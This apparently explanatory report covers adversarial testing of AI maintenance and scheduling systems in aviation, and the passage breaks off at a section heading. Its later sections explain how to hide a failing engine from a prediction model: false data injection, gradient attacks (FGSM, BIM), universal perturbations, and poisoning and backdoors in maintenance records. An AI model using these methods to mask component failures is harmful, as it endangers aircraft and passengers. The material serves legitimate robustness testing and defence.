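# Adversarial testing of AI used in aviation maintenance and scheduling: what it covers and how it is scoped

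## Which systems are tested, and what counts as an adversarial test?

Adversarial testing of AI in aviation maintenance and scheduling is the search, within stated limits, for inputs that make such a system fail. Those inputs may come from an attacker, a worn sensor or bad weather. Airlines and repair organisations use these systems to forecast component failures, inspect aircraft, and assign aircraft, engineers and crews. Most of the systems are not chatbots and need different test methods, because chatbot testers mainly vary the wording of a request, and an input such as a file of engine temperatures has no wording to vary.

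### The systems and their users

A failure-prediction system takes in sensor readings from each flight and usually the aircraft's maintenance history. It outputs a warning or an estimate of remaining useful life (RUL), which is the number of flights, cycles or hours a component has left before failure. An engineer uses this output to decide whether to bring an inspection forward. Military Aerospace's *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* gives the example of a slight rise in engine vibration or a gradual change in hydraulic pressure. Neither would trigger any work by itself, but either can point to a failing part once the system compares it with records from similar aircraft. Because the useful signal is small, a disturbance of about the same size in the opposite direction could hide it.

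Inspection systems analyze photographs, which many operators now take with drones. The software marks dents, cracks, corrosion and lightning damage for a closer look. A certified inspector still decides whether the aircraft is airworthy, though an inspector with thousands of images to review will presumably spend less time on the unmarked ones.

Planning systems take in flight schedules, maintenance due dates, staff, parts and hangar space, and produce a plan that maintenance planners can accept or change. A related task is tail assignment, which means choosing which aircraft flies each flight. Many programs for these tasks do not learn from data. Air France uses mathematical optimisation for tail assignment, according to the optimisation-software company Gurobi. Analysts specify the costs and rules, and a program called a solver searches for the lowest-cost plan that obeys the rules. In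 *Optimisation of Aircraft Maintenance Schedules*, Urquhart, Rahimi and Tingas (2025) assign qualified staff to maintenance tasks with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidate schedules and concentrates its search around the better ones. They tested it on 60 scheduling problems that they generated themselves.

Crew rostering has much the same structure. The inputs are flights, qualifications, and duty and rest rules, and the output is a roster for crew planners. Disruption recovery means quickly redoing this kind of planning after a storm or grounding disrupts the original plan. In *Pratt & Whitney Inspection Issue*, the flight-software company Jeppesen advertises an optimiser that recalculates a whole fleet's schedule when a directive grounds several aircraft at once.

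Language-model assistants are the newest of these systems and the most like a chatbot. A technician or planner types a question, and the assistant uses manuals and records to produce an answer, a report or a draft work order.

### Learned model or conventional optimiser?

Suppliers sell nearly all of this as "AI", and the label tells a tester very little. Three products from 2026 show the difficulty.

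Alaska Airlines (2026) announced that it was the first major airline to deploy Tailsight, a planning platform from a Texas company in which it has invested. Tailsight draws on maintenance systems, flight schedules, staffing, parts availability and the rules on what each station can do, and produces plans that planners compare and refine. The airline attributes the plans to a "high-speed optimization engine" and mentions no learned model. But in one supplier directory (Aviation Week, *Tailsight*), the supplier says machine learning algorithms reconcile forecasts, technician availability and routing, and in another (Aircraft IT, *Tailsight*), it advertises an "AI/ML engine" that mirrors the judgment of experienced planners. Both accounts could be true if, for example, a learned component estimates how long a task takes and passes the estimate to an ordinary optimiser. Neither the airline nor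 the supplier explains what each component does.

Aer Lingus is rolling out AISmartPlan, which matches engineers to aircraft using flight schedules, aircraft availability and workforce constraints. Its parent company, IAG (2026), reports that a three-month trial turned a proof of concept into a working product, and quotes a planning manager who says hours of daily work now take minutes. IAG gives no error rate and does not state the method. According to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning* (2026), the platform also has an AI assistant that answers questions and generates reports. One product may therefore contain both a scheduler and a language-based assistant, which need quite different tests.

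Boeing's Dataliner is a data layer underneath other products. It launched on 20 October, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d’IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026). Boeing built it with Microsoft, partly on Azure AI Foundry, and intends it to support established tools such as Airplane Health Management and new ones, including a "TechOps AI Agent" whose workings the company does not describe. Le Journal de l'Aviation writes that the platform aims to centralise airlines' data, while Boeing promises that airlines can keep data in their own environments without centralising it. Boeing's account is first-hand, but a tester would want to see the actual architecture, because it determines who could alter a record and how many products would then read the altered version.

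It matters which parts of a system are learned, because learned models and conventional optimisers fail differently. A learned model depends on training data that someone can corrupt, and it responds to unusual inputs in ways no engineer specified. A conventional optimiser has no training data, but it fails when its inputs are wrong, its rules omit something, or the problem is too hard to solve in the time available. Hybrid systems have both sets of weaknesses. Filho, Mesquita and Abrahão describe a framework that combines predictive analytics with an optimiser to produce maintenance schedules. In such a design, a bad forecast can produce a bad schedule even if the optimiser works perfectly.

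### C-MAPSS, the usual stand-in for real engines

Airlines and engine makers seldom publish the records of engines that failed, so researchers rely heavily on simulated data from C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a NASA simulator of a turbofan engine. The name also refers to the data sets that NASA's Ames centre made with it. Ürgen and Altınel (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance*, explain that each row covers one flight cycle of one engine and holds three operating settings (altitude, Mach number and throttle position) and 21 sensor channels. The training engines run until they fail, so counting back from the last row gives the correct remaining life at any earlier point.

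Two of the subsets, FD001 and FD004, appear repeatedly. FD001 is the easier one, with 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all operating at a single sea-level condition and all with the same fault, a degrading high-pressure compressor. FD004 has 249 training engines and 248 test engines, six operating conditions, and faults in the fan as well as the compressor.

The 21 channels contain less independent information than their number suggests. In FD001, six channels and the settings never vary, so Ürgen and Altınel trained on the other 15 channels. Some channels are not measurements, since demanded fan speed is a command and several others are ratios. In FD001, the static pressure at the compressor outlet has the strongest correlation with remaining life (−0.78), and the ratio of fuel flow to that same pressure has the strongest positive correlation (0.75). Corrected fan speed is tied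 even more closely to two other channels, because it is the physical fan speed adjusted for the air temperature at the inlet. If a tester alters one fan speed and leaves the other two channels alone, the three values become inconsistent, and a consistency check could catch the mismatch if it is larger than the sensor noise.

Ürgen and Altınel follow common practice and cap the correct answer for an engine's remaining life at 125 cycles, assuming that early wear does not shorten the engine's life. A model trained this way learns to give roughly the same answer for every healthy engine, so the errors worth testing for are in the last 125 cycles.

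The simulated data is cleaner and more complete than an airline's real records. Operators remove most real engines long before they fail, so complete trajectories (records that run from installation to failure) are scarce outside a simulator. The simulated records also contain no errors from loose connectors or from engines entered under the wrong serial number. Ürgen and Altınel study combat aircraft, but they use the same simulated commercial turbofans, with multipliers added to imitate hard flying.

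### One engine, five kinds of test

A hypothetical engine with the 15 channels of FD001 illustrates how an adversarial test differs from similar tests. The engine has 20 flights left, and a maintenance model (a learned model that predicts, detects or classifies faults in aircraft components) predicts 24. The airline schedules a removal whenever the prediction is 30 or lower, so the alarm correctly goes off.

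Average-case validation measures a model's average error on engines it has not seen. Ürgen and Altınel report a root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily, of 13.28 cycles on FD001. They also report an AUC of 0.9973 at a 30-cycle threshold, where 1 means the model ranks every engine close to failure ahead of every engine that is not. Both are good results, but they are based on the simulator's unaltered readings and do not measure how the model performs when the same engines' readings are slightly altered.

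Random-noise testing alters the readings but can miss a failure. Suppose that the model behaves like a weighted sum near this engine's values. Suppose also that the perturbation budget (the stated limit on how large a change may be and which inputs it may touch) lets each channel move the prediction up or down by half a flight. If a coin toss decides the direction for each channel, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.5 × √15, or about 1.9 flights. To silence the alarm, the prediction has to rise by more than 6 flights, so at least 14 of the 15 channels must raise it. That happens in 16 of the 32,768 combinations, or once in 2,048 trials on average. A tester who ran 500 noisy copies would have a 78% chance of seeing no failure.

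An adversarial test uses the same budget but deliberately searches for the bad combination. It pushes all 15 channels upwards, so the prediction rises by 7.5, to 31.5, and the alarm does not sound. The system has missed a failure by reporting a failing component as healthy. With n channels of equal weight, the typical random shift grows with √n and the worst shift grows with n, so the gap widens as the number of sensors increases. Real neural networks are not weighted sums, so finding the bad direction takes an attack algorithm, but the same reasoning explains why noise tests can be falsely reassuring.

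Whether the failure matters depends on the budget. Fifteen independent sensors will hardly ever all drift in the worst directions by chance, but a shared calibration error might move several at once, and an attacker with access to the data file could move all of them. If no fault or attacker could produce the combination, the failure has little practical importance. Disagreements over such results are usually about the budget, so the tester should set the budget and define what counts as a failure before the search begins.

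IT penetration testing instead looks for ways to break into the computers. For this engine, penetration testers might find a weak password on the server that stores the readings. That finding would be useful, because an attacker would need some such opening. But a report that found no weaknesses would not change the 31.5, and a faulty sensor can send wrong readings without anyone breaking in. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. They write that many AI systems are open both to attacks on the learned model and to attacks that resemble ordinary cybersecurity intrusions, and they leave the intrusions to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

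Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change can cause the failure. For a weighted sum, the proof only requires addition. At half a flight per channel, the prediction can reach 31.5, so the proof fails. At 0.4, it can reach 30 at most, so the alarm is certain to sound whatever the 15 channels do within that limit. For a large neural network, the calculation is much harder, and verification tools often produce bounds too loose to be useful. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the machine-learning algorithms in common use lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often relies on, and that many advances in defence have been adopted because they appear to work in practice. An adversarial test that finds one failure within the budget proves that the system can fail, but finding none does not prove that it cannot, because the search may have been poor.

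Stress tests with hand-picked settings are similar to adversarial tests. Ürgen and Altınel built a simulator that applies controlled stress multipliers to an FD001 engine and shows how the prediction changes. This would become an adversarial test if a program varied the multipliers to search for a missed failure.

### Red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, a group acts as an opponent and attacks the whole working process, not just the model. The group can target the model, the data pipeline, or the organisation that acts on the output, and the invented engine looks different at each level.

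At the model, the testers hold the engine's readings and the budget, and their result is a number, 31.5.

At the data pipeline, testers have to get the altered readings to the model by the route that real readings take, from the sensor through the aircraft's recorder and the download to the airline's database. A range check rejects some changes that worked at the desk. But the pipeline also has weaknesses that testers at the desk wouldn't have looked for. For example, if they can attach a healthy engine's record to the failing engine's serial number, they can make the model miss the failure without calculating subtle changes to the readings. Shared feeds deserve particular attention. ExecutiveBiz's *Boeing, Shift5 Partner on Aircraft Fault, Cyber Detection* describes a plan for military aircraft, starting with the C-17 transport, in which one set of onboard hardware supplies both Boeing's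 fault prediction and Shift5's intrusion monitoring. Someone who controlled that feed might be able to hide both a fault and the tampering, and a test of either product alone would be unlikely to reveal this.

At the organisation level, the prediction of 31.5 reaches a planner, who may find it odd and may have a recent inspection report to compare it with. The test ends with a decision about the engine. This level is the most informative for safety but also the most demanding, because it takes up working staff's time and needs safeguards to keep test records from affecting real maintenance.

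Outside aviation maintenance, the US military's research agency DARPA has run two programmes on adversarial testing of systems other than chatbots. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) concentrated on defences for systems that recognise images, sound and video, and its researchers released Armory, a shared test bed for running attacks against defences under the same conditions. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aimed to build a red team that could assess AI-enabled battlefield systems such as air and ground vehicles. Of the aviation systems described here, image-based inspection is the closest to GARD's work, while sensor forecasts and schedules have much less in common with it.

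### Threat models and the NIST taxonomy

If a test involves an attacker, the testers need a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. Vassilev and colleagues define the standard terms. NIST still lists their March 2025 edition as final, although it has flagged an error on one page of the index of attacks.

One taxonomy sorts attackers' goals into three kinds. An integrity violation makes the model produce the prediction the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies other users timely access to the system, which in disruption recovery could do as much harm as a wrong answer. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data.

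A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but testers still use them to find out how the system performs in the worst case.

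The taxonomy's list of attacker capabilities applies readily to an airline. Anyone who can change readings before they reach a finished model has testing data control. A repair shop that records why it removed a component has some control over the training data and its labels. A software supplier may control the model or its source code, and a customer with a login has query access.

Evasion means altering the inputs to a finished model, as with the 15 pushed channels. Poisoning means altering the data a model learns from. If the repair shop recorded several failed compressors as routine removals, a model trained on those records could learn to treat the warning signs as normal. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error, so the attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input.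 In model extraction, the attacker queries the model to learn about it. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as a privacy attack, but the greater worry for an airline may be that an attacker with a good copy of the model can rehearse an evasion attack in private.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so it does not cover the worn sensor or the bad-weather day. Much of it also assumes a learned model. Training-data poisoning, for example, does not apply to a solver that has no training data, although false inputs can still mislead the solver.

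### What MITRE ATLAS adds

NIST's categories describe what an attack does to a model, but they include less about how an attacker gets into a position to carry it out. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, covers more of this in ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of techniques arranged by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at a given stage. One tactic in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is gaining some level of access to the model. The catalogue extends ATT&CK, MITRE's older and widely used catalogue of attacks on computer networks, so an airline's security staff can use one set of terms to trace an intrusion from a stolen login to an altered prediction. ATLAS also includes case studies and mitigations.

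ATLAS changes quickly, so a test plan should name the release it relies on. The catalogue held 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) and roughly 101 by the May 2026 release (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*). MITRE (2026) identifies threats to language models and to AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, as an area of expansion. This expansion is useful for testing a maintenance assistant, but the catalogue's growth is not evidence that it better covers the sensor data used in engine forecasts.

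MITRE ATLAS grades the evidence behind each attack technique, which may be its most helpful feature for aviation. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. An attack that has succeeded only against a model trained on C-MAPSS is therefore feasible. To count as demonstrated, it would have to work in something like an airline's own data pipeline.

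## How could a wrong output reach an aircraft, and what would stop it?

A wrong output from a maintenance or scheduling system affects an aircraft only through what people and other programs do with it. For example, someone might leave a worn part in place, remove a good one, or dispatch an aircraft or crew that should have stayed on the ground. Several barriers can prevent this, and most are older than machine learning. The main dispute is whether they still work as well once staff rely on AI tools.

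### From a sensor reading to an engine removal

*Machine Learning Requirements for the Airworthiness of Structural Health Monitoring Systems* (El Mir, King and colleagues, 2023) describes how an Airbus A320 collects its readings. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature and pressure. A data bus, the standard link between the aircraft's electronic units, carries the readings to a data management unit, which records them. The airline then runs its maintenance model on the readings, an engineer reviews the result, and a planner finds a hangar slot and a spare engine.

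The earlier hypothetical engine has 20 flights left, but altered readings raise the prediction from 24 to 31.5, just above the removal threshold of 30. The engineer gets no warning, the planner schedules no work, and the engine keeps flying. Later steps in this chain are unlikely to catch the error, because nobody has a reason to look at the engine.

One wrong prediction may do no harm, because the model predicts again after every flight. Suppose its ordinary error stays at four flights and the altered readings keep adding 7.5 more. Two flights later the prediction is 29.5 and the alarm sounds, with 18 flights left. Without the alteration it would have sounded with 26 left, so the warning is eight flights late. The delay matters only if the airline needs more than 18 flights to arrange the removal. To keep the alarm silent until the last flight, the altered readings would have to add more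 than 25 flights, over three times what the perturbation budget allows. Testers who examine single rows of data would report the missed failure at 20 flights and overlook the alarm two flights later.

If the error lasts, only the barriers that don't depend on the prediction remain. A scheduled inspection may find the damage before the engine fails. If the engine fails in flight, a twin-engined airliner can continue on the other one. But this redundancy is weaker when both engines have the same problem. They may have flown the same routes through the same dust and heat, and if those conditions make the model's prediction wrong for one engine, it will probably be wrong for the other too.

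### Why missed failures and false alarms have different costs

A missed failure can end in an in-flight shutdown, a diversion or, for some parts, an accident. A false alarm usually costs a removal, a spare part and some hours on the ground. Let *p* be the probability that a component fails before the next chance to replace it, *M* the cost of a missed failure and *F* the cost of an unneeded removal. Removing the component is cheaper on average when

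*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed failure costs 49 times as much as an unneeded removal, the airline should remove the component once the probability of failure exceeds 2%. At exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 removals will be unneeded. El Mir and colleagues similarly argue that airlines must be willing to remove serviceable parts, even at a higher short-term cost, to get the full benefit of prediction.

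The formula suits parts whose failure causes a delay, but it is a poor guide for parts whose failure could cause an accident, because an airline cannot simply weigh that risk against the cost of a hangar slot.

False alarms also create safety risks. Mechanics can damage an aircraft while opening it up to reach a healthy part, and staff who repeatedly find nothing wrong may stop acting on the alarms. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models rely on software-checking tools, names false alarms as a frequent cause. If a model raises too many false alarms, staff may therefore ignore its correct warnings and miss real failures.

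### EASA's corrosion and thermography examples

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, works through two maintenance examples in *Concept Paper Issue 02*, its preliminary guidance on machine learning. The paper sorts systems by how they divide work with people. A Level 1A system helps a person gather or analyse information, and a Level 1B system helps the person decide. A Level 2 system also takes actions automatically, under human direction or supervision. Level 3 covers more advanced automation.

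The corrosion example concerns planning. Airlines currently inspect whole fleets for corrosion at fixed intervals, which they occasionally adjust based on what inspectors find. EASA describes a model that would instead estimate the corrosion risk at each location on each aircraft. Its inputs would include where the aircraft has been, rainfall, temperature, de-icing agents, pollutants, the type of cargo (such as seafood) and findings from the rest of the fleet. Airlines would inspect heavily exposed aircraft earlier and could inspect lightly exposed ones later, since delaying an inspection saves money and reduces the risk of damage from opening up the structure.

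EASA formally classes this system as Level 1A because it gives the maintenance engineer information without suggesting an action. But in the same text, EASA also says that a first version would be Level 1B, and that the choice between 1A and 1B would depend on whether the system issues regular reports or warnings at a set threshold. A later version that scheduled inspections without human involvement could reach Level 3A.

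In the thermography example, an inspector warms a composite part and photographs it with an infrared camera. Water or separated layers change how the material holds and conducts heat, so they appear as patches in the image. The system highlights suspicious areas and gives the type and severity of the damage. The inspector then decides whether the structure is sound, has damage within the permitted limits, or needs a closer inspection or repair. EASA classes the system as Level 1B and expects it to make inspections more consistent, since much maintenance happens at night and human attention varies over the day.

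EASA also proposes an equipment check in which the user trains the model on a data set that the aircraft manufacturer defines, then shows that the model classifies every standard sample correctly. This should expose a badly calibrated system. But manufacturers make these samples from test pieces with artificial defects, so a perfect score does not show how the system handles a defect that looks different.

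In the thermography example, the inspector makes the final decision and signs off the inspection. Any higher level of automation would need changes to the regulations. EASA still warns of "complacency and over-reliance". If the system classifies a detail as harmless, an inspector who is very confident in the system may check that detail less thoroughly. EASA adds that missed damage can affect safety, because many inspections are meant to find damage before it grows to a critical size.

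The corrosion example includes no such warning, although an error there may be harder to catch. An inspector is still looking at the part when the thermography system misses a defect, but if the corrosion model wrongly reports low risk and the engineer postpones the inspection, nobody looks at the part until the later date. The AI level describes how much of the decision the machine makes, so a 1A rating doesn't mean that an error would do less harm than at 1B.

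### From a wrong record to a flown schedule

A scheduler can cause harm even when every program in the chain works as designed. Suppose an aircraft must have an inspection within 40 flight hours, but a data-entry error puts 140 in the record. The solver, which minimizes cost, schedules 60 hours of flying before the aircraft's next night at a station with a hangar. The legality check, a separate program that tests the schedule against fixed rules, compares 60 with 140 and passes the plan. The planner sees a cheap schedule with no warnings and accepts it. The aircraft flies 20 hours past its limit unless someone compares the plan with another record, such as the aircraft's maintenance log.

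An overdue maintenance task like this one endangers a particular aircraft, while an illegal or fatiguing duty endangers whichever flights the crew operates. A crew can be exhausted within the legal limits, and a duty that was legal when the planner approved it can become illegal after a few hours of delay. Duty-time rules also change. India's aviation regulator fined IndiGo after a breakdown in December 2025, and Firstpost reports that the violations included improper implementation of revised duty-time rules. A legality check that still contained the old rules would pass rosters that break the new ones.

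Crews are a barrier because a pilot can report being too tired to fly. The airline then has to find another pilot or cancel the flight, and during a large disruption it may have no other pilot available.

| Error | Possible consequence | Barrier | How the barrier can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a failing part as healthy | The part stays on the aircraft and fails in service | Scheduled inspection | The airline has postponed the inspection because of the model's output |
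| The same error on two similar parts | Both parts fail close together | Redundancy | Shared wear or a shared data fault affects both |
| Image software leaves damage unmarked | The damage grows towards a critical size | Inspector sign-off | The inspector looks mainly at marked areas |
| Model reports a healthy part as failing | Unneeded removal, delay, damage during access | Engineer's review | After many false alarms, staff also dismiss true ones |
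| Record shows the wrong due date | Overdue maintenance task | Legality check | The check reads the same wrong record |
| Scheduler omits a new duty limit | Illegal or fatiguing duty | Legality check, crew fatigue report | The check has the old rules, and no spare crew is available |
| Recovery plan uses old crew locations | Flights without crews across the network | Human schedulers | Changes arrive faster than staff can process them |

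### Southwest in December 2022

A network-wide breakdown can cause harm without making any single flight unsafe, because the airline cannot bring aircraft, crews and passengers back together. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), Southwest Airlines cancelled or significantly delayed over 16,900 flights between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, affecting more than two million passengers. The department imposed a $140 million penalty for violations involving refunds, flight notifications and customer service. It closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding either way. The official findings therefore do not establish what part the software played in the disruption.

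Two witnesses described the causes at a Senate hearing, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Watterson (2023) was the airline's chief operating officer and Murray (2023) was president of its pilots' union, so both had a side to defend. Their accounts agree on much of how the failure happened. The software was conventional, and neither witness mentions a learned model.

Watterson testified that a winter storm shut down most flying at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of the flight crews were based. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, so when a crew could not fly its first flight, its later flights had no crew either. Last-minute cancellations then came so quickly that schedulers could not keep the crew records up to date. The crew software kept running, but without current assignments it could not reassign anyone. The airline eventually cancelled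 two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December to get crews and aircraft back into position.

Murray adds that two of Southwest's programs could produce conflicting plans. An optimiser known as the Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews, which a separate tool, SkySolver, rearranged. Murray says other airlines used SkySolver during the storm without trouble. If so, the fault lay in how Southwest used and connected its systems. The union also estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours, so the breakdown probably caused fatiguing duties too.

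A test that gave either optimiser accurate crew locations would not have reproduced this failure. The tester would have had to delay the updates, or send in cancellations faster than people could process them.

Southwest has since bought better recovery tools. In *Order 2025-12-4* (2025), the U.S. Department of Transportation replaced the last $11 million of the airline's fine with credit for a $112.4 million investment in network control, including aircraft and crew recovery optimisers. The department attributes Southwest's rise to third of ten large US carriers in punctuality and completed flights to investments such as this one. This is weak evidence for the optimisers in particular, because the airline spent over $1 billion on its operations and changed many things at once.

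IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights in three days, according to News On AIR (2026). An inquiry by India's regulator blamed "over-optimisation of operations" and deficient software support, among other causes, and found too little operational buffer, according to The Tribune's *DGCA slaps 22 cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions*. A solver that minimises cost will remove spare crews and idle aircraft unless someone constrains it to keep them. The resulting schedule can pass every legality check and still collapse when operations are disrupted.

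### Does human sign-off keep an advisory tool safe?

The argument for treating advisory tools as low-risk is that they change nothing by themselves. A qualified person can inspect an aircraft that the model classifies as healthy, or reject an inspection that it recommends. EASA reasons similarly about thermography. As long as a human makes the final decision, the risks arise in combination with human factors, and airlines already have safety management systems for those. The counterargument is that people may sign off work differently once they have the tool, even though the procedure stays the same. Bertovic, who studies human error in non-destructive testing at BAM, Germany's federal materials research institute, reports that automation reduces some known errors but creates new risks, including over-reliance and loss of skill.

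The clearest numbers on over-reliance come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. The share fell less for very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

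Those radiologists mostly went wrong by following bad advice, which researchers call an error of commission. In aircraft inspection, the greater worry is an error of omission, where the person overlooks damage because the tool did not flag it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a medical study in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without help.

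Other experiments found much less over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. But the experiment measured only errors of commission. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) studied a task closer to aircraft inspection and also found little over-reliance, although incorrect AI output sometimes made fault detection worse. The researchers suggest their AI may have been too unreliable for people to depend on.

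If that explanation is right, a better tool could weaken the human check. Most inspected parts have no flaw, as *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability* points out, and the work is tedious. An inspector with a good tool may therefore see thousands of correctly unmarked images in a row, far more than the 10 correct answers that preceded the mammography errors. The effort needed to correct the tool also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work.

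Relying too much on an AI tool can leave an airline worse off than having no tool if the tool starts missing more defects and nobody notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector working alone misses 10% of defects. A tool misses 5%, and the inspector, now less careful, misses half of the defects that the tool leaves unmarked. Together they miss 2.5%, so the airline is still better off with the tool. Now suppose that a dirty lens or an attacker raises the tool's miss rate to 60% without anyone noticing. Together they miss 30%, three times as many as the inspector alone. Ordinary validation covers the first situation, and an adversarial test looks for the second. The test also needs to include the inspector, because the number of defects that get through depends on both the inspector and the tool.

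Airlines can reduce over-reliance by having inspectors record their own judgment before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this works in AI-assisted decisions generally. The extra step takes time, though, and airlines buy the tool partly to save time.

Sign-off gives much less protection when the tool changes the inspection programme. El Mir and colleagues note that monitoring how an aircraft is used can lead to changes in its inspection intervals. They also describe damage tolerance, an approach in which cracks must grow slowly enough for scheduled inspections to find them in time. Suppose a crack takes 12,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical, and each inspection has an independent 10% chance of missing it. Inspections every 4,000 flights give three chances to find the crack, and all three fail once in 1,000 cases. Inspections every 6,000 flights give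 only two chances, and both fail once in 100 cases, so the risk is ten times higher even though the inspectors are just as careful. The longer interval may be justified if the model has correctly identified an aircraft whose damage grows more slowly, but if the model is wrong, fewer inspections remain to reveal the mistake. An airline that lengthens intervals would therefore do well to keep inspecting a random sample of aircraft on the old schedule.

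## How can an attacker mislead a maintenance model?

An attacker can mislead a maintenance model by altering the sensor readings or photographs it receives, or the records it is trained on. The main aviation experiments alter sensor readings from the simulated turbofan engines of C-MAPSS. These attacks often multiplied the prediction error several times. It is much less clear whether anyone could make the same changes to an airline's data, or whether the altered predictions would change a maintenance decision.

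### False data injection

The simplest attack adds chosen numbers to the readings before they reach the model. If a sensor's true readings are the series X and the attacker's changes are the series F, the model receives

Z = X + F, with Z_min ≤ Z ≤ Z_max throughout.

The limits are the lowest and highest values that the system accepts. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) points out that an attacker could look them up in the vendor's data sheets. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works.

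Mode and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on the FD001 engines. The convolutional network (CNN) slides short filters along the record of recent flights, while the LSTM and GRU process the record one flight at a time and keep a running summary. The attack changed the readings of only three of the 21 sensors (two temperatures and a pressure), because a real attacker would probably not control them all. The attack began at cycle 130, when wear typically starts to show in these engines, and either continued to the end of the record or stopped after 20 cycles. One version made random changes of 0.01% to 0.05%, and another made a constant change of 0.02%.

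On 37 test engines with long enough records, continuous random changes raised the CNN's root mean squared error (RMSE) from 7.50 cycles to 139.15, and the constant change raised it to 85.07. The GRU was least affected, but its error still rose from 5.36 cycles to 43.80 with the random changes and 35.38 with the constant change.

The 20-cycle attack did less damage, with random changes raising the GRU's error to 19.30. But on one engine the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover, because the networks use the last 80 or 100 cycles as input and false readings stay there long after the attacker has stopped. A GRU that used 70 cycles instead of 80 was less accurate without an attack (RMSE 6.89), but attacks affected it least.

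### One step, many steps, or one pattern for every engine

False data injection does not target any particular weakness in the model, whereas a gradient attack does. The gradient measures how much a model's output or error would change if each input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here x is the set of readings, ε is the perturbation budget, and J is the model's error. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each reading moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the error.

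A hypothetical linear model shows how much the direction matters. Suppose it predicts RUL as a constant plus a weighted sum of 14 sensor readings, each scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and given a weight of 6 cycles per unit. With a budget of 0.05, changing one reading can shift the prediction by 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 cycles.

- FGSM makes all 14 sensors push the same way, so the prediction shifts by 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 cycles.
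- With random signs, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.3 × √14, or about 1.1 cycles.
- An attacker who controls only two sensors can shift the prediction by 0.6 cycles.

If the weights *w* are unequal, the worst shift is ε Σ|*w*|, and random signs give a shift with standard deviation ε √(Σ*w*²). If the prediction falls by one cycle each flight, a shift of 4.2 cycles delays the removal alarm by four or five flights, while a shift of 0.6 delays it by one flight at most.

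FGSM as written does not always make an engine look healthier. The loss J is usually the squared error, so the attack raises predictions that are already too high and lowers those that are too low. An attacker who wants a failure to go undetected would instead use the gradient of the prediction itself to raise every engine's predicted life.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

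x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇J(x′)))

The step size is α, and the clip function keeps every reading within ε of its true value. BIM has no advantage against the linear model, whose gradient for a given engine points the same way everywhere. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the readings move, so one big step can overshoot, while BIM can adjust its direction after each smaller step.

FGSM and BIM calculate a new set of changes for every input. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, U, that the attacker can add to any engine's readings. Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, look for a U that stays within the budget and satisfies

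f(X + U) > 1.1 × Y

for 99% of the inputs, where f is the model and Y is the true remaining life. In other words, the model should overpredict by more than 10%. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through the inputs one at a time. If the current pattern does not fool the model on an input, the algorithm adds the smallest further change along the gradient that does, then trims the pattern back to the budget. It stops when it reaches the 99% target or after three passes.

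Basak and colleagues chose overprediction because it leads to missed failures rather than false alarms. In the linear model, their universal pattern would also be the worst pattern for each engine. The method works on a neural network to the extent that the network responds to changes similarly for different engines.

### What the attacks did to C-MAPSS models

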